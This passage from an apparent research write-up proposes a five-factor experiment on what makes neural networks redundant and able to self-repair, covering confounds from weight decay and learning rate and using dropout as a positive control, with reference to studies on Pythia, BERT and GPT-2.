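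Because Pythia was trained without dropout, these results add to the evidence that backup responses occur without it. But Gupta and colleagues measure the backup response as the net change in all remaining heads and MLPs, apart from two copy suppression heads per model, so it may include reduced suppression by other components.

The net change can also hide responses that partly cancel. After similar damage to the 12-billion-parameter model, the remaining heads together added only about 0.07 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues held the main responding heads at their normal outputs, the damage increased by about 0.30 logits. It took 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive response in this model, but only one in the 1-billion-parameter model. The larger model is therefore less redundant when measured by the amount repaired, but more redundant when measured by the number of heads that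 respond.

### A design with five factors

One design uses a small network with four blocks and no normalization. Each block passes a vector of 64 numbers through a hidden layer of GELU units to produce a new vector of the same size. The network adds this vector to the block's input if it has residual connections, and otherwise replaces the input with it.

Each training example contains 20 features that are either present or absent, and a cue that asks whether a particular pair of them is present. The experiment follows one pair. In half the runs, a single cue asks for this pair. In the other half, eight different cues do, each an eighth as often. The network therefore needs the pair equally often in both versions. The factors and their levels are:

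| Factor | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units per block | 64 | 512 |
| Residual connections | Absent | Present |
| Weight decay | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Minibatch noise | All 4,096 examples at each step | 32 examples at each step |
| Cues for the same pair | 1 | 8 |

Five factors with two levels each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and five random seeds per combination give 160 runs. All runs use the same learning rate, initialization scheme and number of steps. Fixing the number of steps ensures that weight decay is applied equally often with large and small batches.

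The effect of weight decay is the average redundancy in the 80 runs with it minus the average in the 80 runs without it. If the standard deviation between seeds is 10 percentage points, this difference has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Changing one factor at a time, with five seeds per setting, would give a standard error of about 6.3 points. The full design is more precise because every run contributes to the estimate for every factor, and it also shows how the factors interact.

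A half-fraction uses only 16 combinations, or 80 runs. To choose them, write each low level as −1 and each high level as +1, and keep the combinations whose five numbers multiply to +1. The standard error rises to about 2.2 points. The drawback is that, in every remaining run,

width × residual connections = decay × noise × cues.

The interaction between width and residual connections therefore has the same estimate as the interaction among the other three factors. Every other two-factor interaction also shares its estimate with a three-factor interaction, and each single factor's effect is mixed with the interaction among the other four.

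This is a serious problem when any one of several causes can produce copies on its own. Suppose copies form whenever decay, noise or the number of cues is high, while width and residual connections have no effect. In the half-fraction, copies form in every combination where width and residual connections are both high or both low, but in only 75% of those where one is high and the other low. An experimenter who ignored three-factor interactions would wrongly report that width and residual connections interact.

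If 160 runs are too many, it may be better to keep all 32 combinations and use two seeds for each. That takes 64 runs and gives a standard error of about 2.5 points, nearly as low as the half-fraction's, without confounding any effects.

The design leaves out initial scale, sharpness, interference and deliberate breakages, which would need follow-up experiments. Its networks also have no attention heads, so any result about backup components would need a second test in a transformer.

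### Confounds

In networks with normalization, weight decay also changes the effective learning rate. If a layer's output is normalized, doubling all its weights leaves the network's function unchanged but halves the gradient. Because the weights are also twice as large, each step rotates them only a quarter as far. Weight decay shrinks the weights, so each step rotates them further.

Under plain stochastic gradient descent, the weights settle at a length where growth from the gradients balances weight decay. Each step then turns them by about √(2ηλ) radians, or 0.01 for a learning rate η of 0.1 and a decay λ of 0.0005. Without decay, the weights keep growing, so each step turns them less. Switching off decay could therefore reduce redundancy by weakening the effects of noise and step size. One control is to adjust the learning rate in the runs without decay so that each step turns the weights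 as far as it does in the runs with decay.

The best learning rate depends on width. In the parallel-path model with one weight per path, the top curvature equals the number of paths, so gradient descent is stable only below a learning rate of 2/64 ≈ 0.031 with 64 paths and 2/512 ≈ 0.004 with 512. A rate that suits the narrow network may therefore make the wide one unstable. But tuning the rate separately for each width also changes the strength of minibatch noise. The experimenter should run the width comparison both with a shared rate and with tuned rates, and trust an effect more if it appears in both.

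Surplus components can also change the loss. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simple attention model in which redundant heads add lasting variance under stochastic gradient descent, unless the attention normalization suppresses it. The paper contrasts this model with models of in-context learning, where surplus components eventually become harmless.

Experiments should compare runs at equal loss because redundancy can change as a network learns. *Learning to Forget Attention* (2026) measured how well a linear formula could predict the output of attention from its input activations. In a GPT-2 model trained from scratch, this kind of redundancy rose from 0.52 after 10,000 steps to 0.72 after 300,000. A setting that only speeds up training could therefore make networks look more redundant at any given step.

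Runs usually take different numbers of steps to reach the same loss, so weight decay has more time to act in the slower ones. The experimenter should save checkpoints and compare the runs both at a loss they all reach and at the same step. Faster learning may explain a difference that appears only at the same step, while the extra steps may explain one that appears only at equal loss.

### Dropout as a positive control

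If none of the five factors changed redundancy, the measures might be too insensitive. Adding dropout to one of the combinations would test this, since dropout should reduce the damage from removing any one unit. To test for backups in later blocks, the experimenter should drop whole blocks, because a backup would have to compensate for the loss of a whole block.

Dropout is a poor control for the other two measures, weight distance and linear predictability. It can separate clones, and Nanda and colleagues found that it barely changed how many units a new classifier could do without. Networks with deliberately copied units, like those Joudaki and colleagues built, would be a better control for both.

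*Drop Dropout* (2025) reports experiments with dropout in larger language models: BERT, which fills in missing words, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers trained them at several dropout rates for one pass through the training text. The models trained without dropout did better at language modelling, grammar, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only early in training also gave worse results than using none.

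These models share an architecture, but some were trained with dropout and some without, so they would allow the comparison missing from studies of self-repair. It is unclear whether the trained models are publicly available, and no one appears to have published measurements of self-repair in them.

*Drop Dropout* reports that a method for editing facts by altering a model's weights worked better in models trained without dropout. This could happen if dropout makes a model store each fact in more places, so that editing one copy leaves others intact. But a method that edits activations worked equally well with and without dropout, and neither test measured the number of copies.

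*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32c* (Thomas, 2026) describes training a small language model without dropout and uploading it to Hugging Face. Comparing it with a matching model trained with dropout would make a pilot study that needs little compute, but one run of each kind could not separate the effect of dropout from chance differences between runs.

Any such model must also have learned the task used to measure repair. In Pythia-160M, the name mover in layer 4 appeared only after about 4 billion tokens, so a model trained on 1 billion tokens might have no name movers to remove.

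Suppression can also take time to develop. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied a head that suppresses the repeated name in Pythia-160M. In the fully trained model, replacing this head's output with its average reduced the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13. Earlier in training, when the model did worse than chance on the task, the head's suppression was still weak. A lack of self-repair in a briefly trained model could therefore mean only that the components had not yet formed. The experimenter should first check that models trained with and without dropout both perform the task well, then remove equal amounts of direct effect from each.
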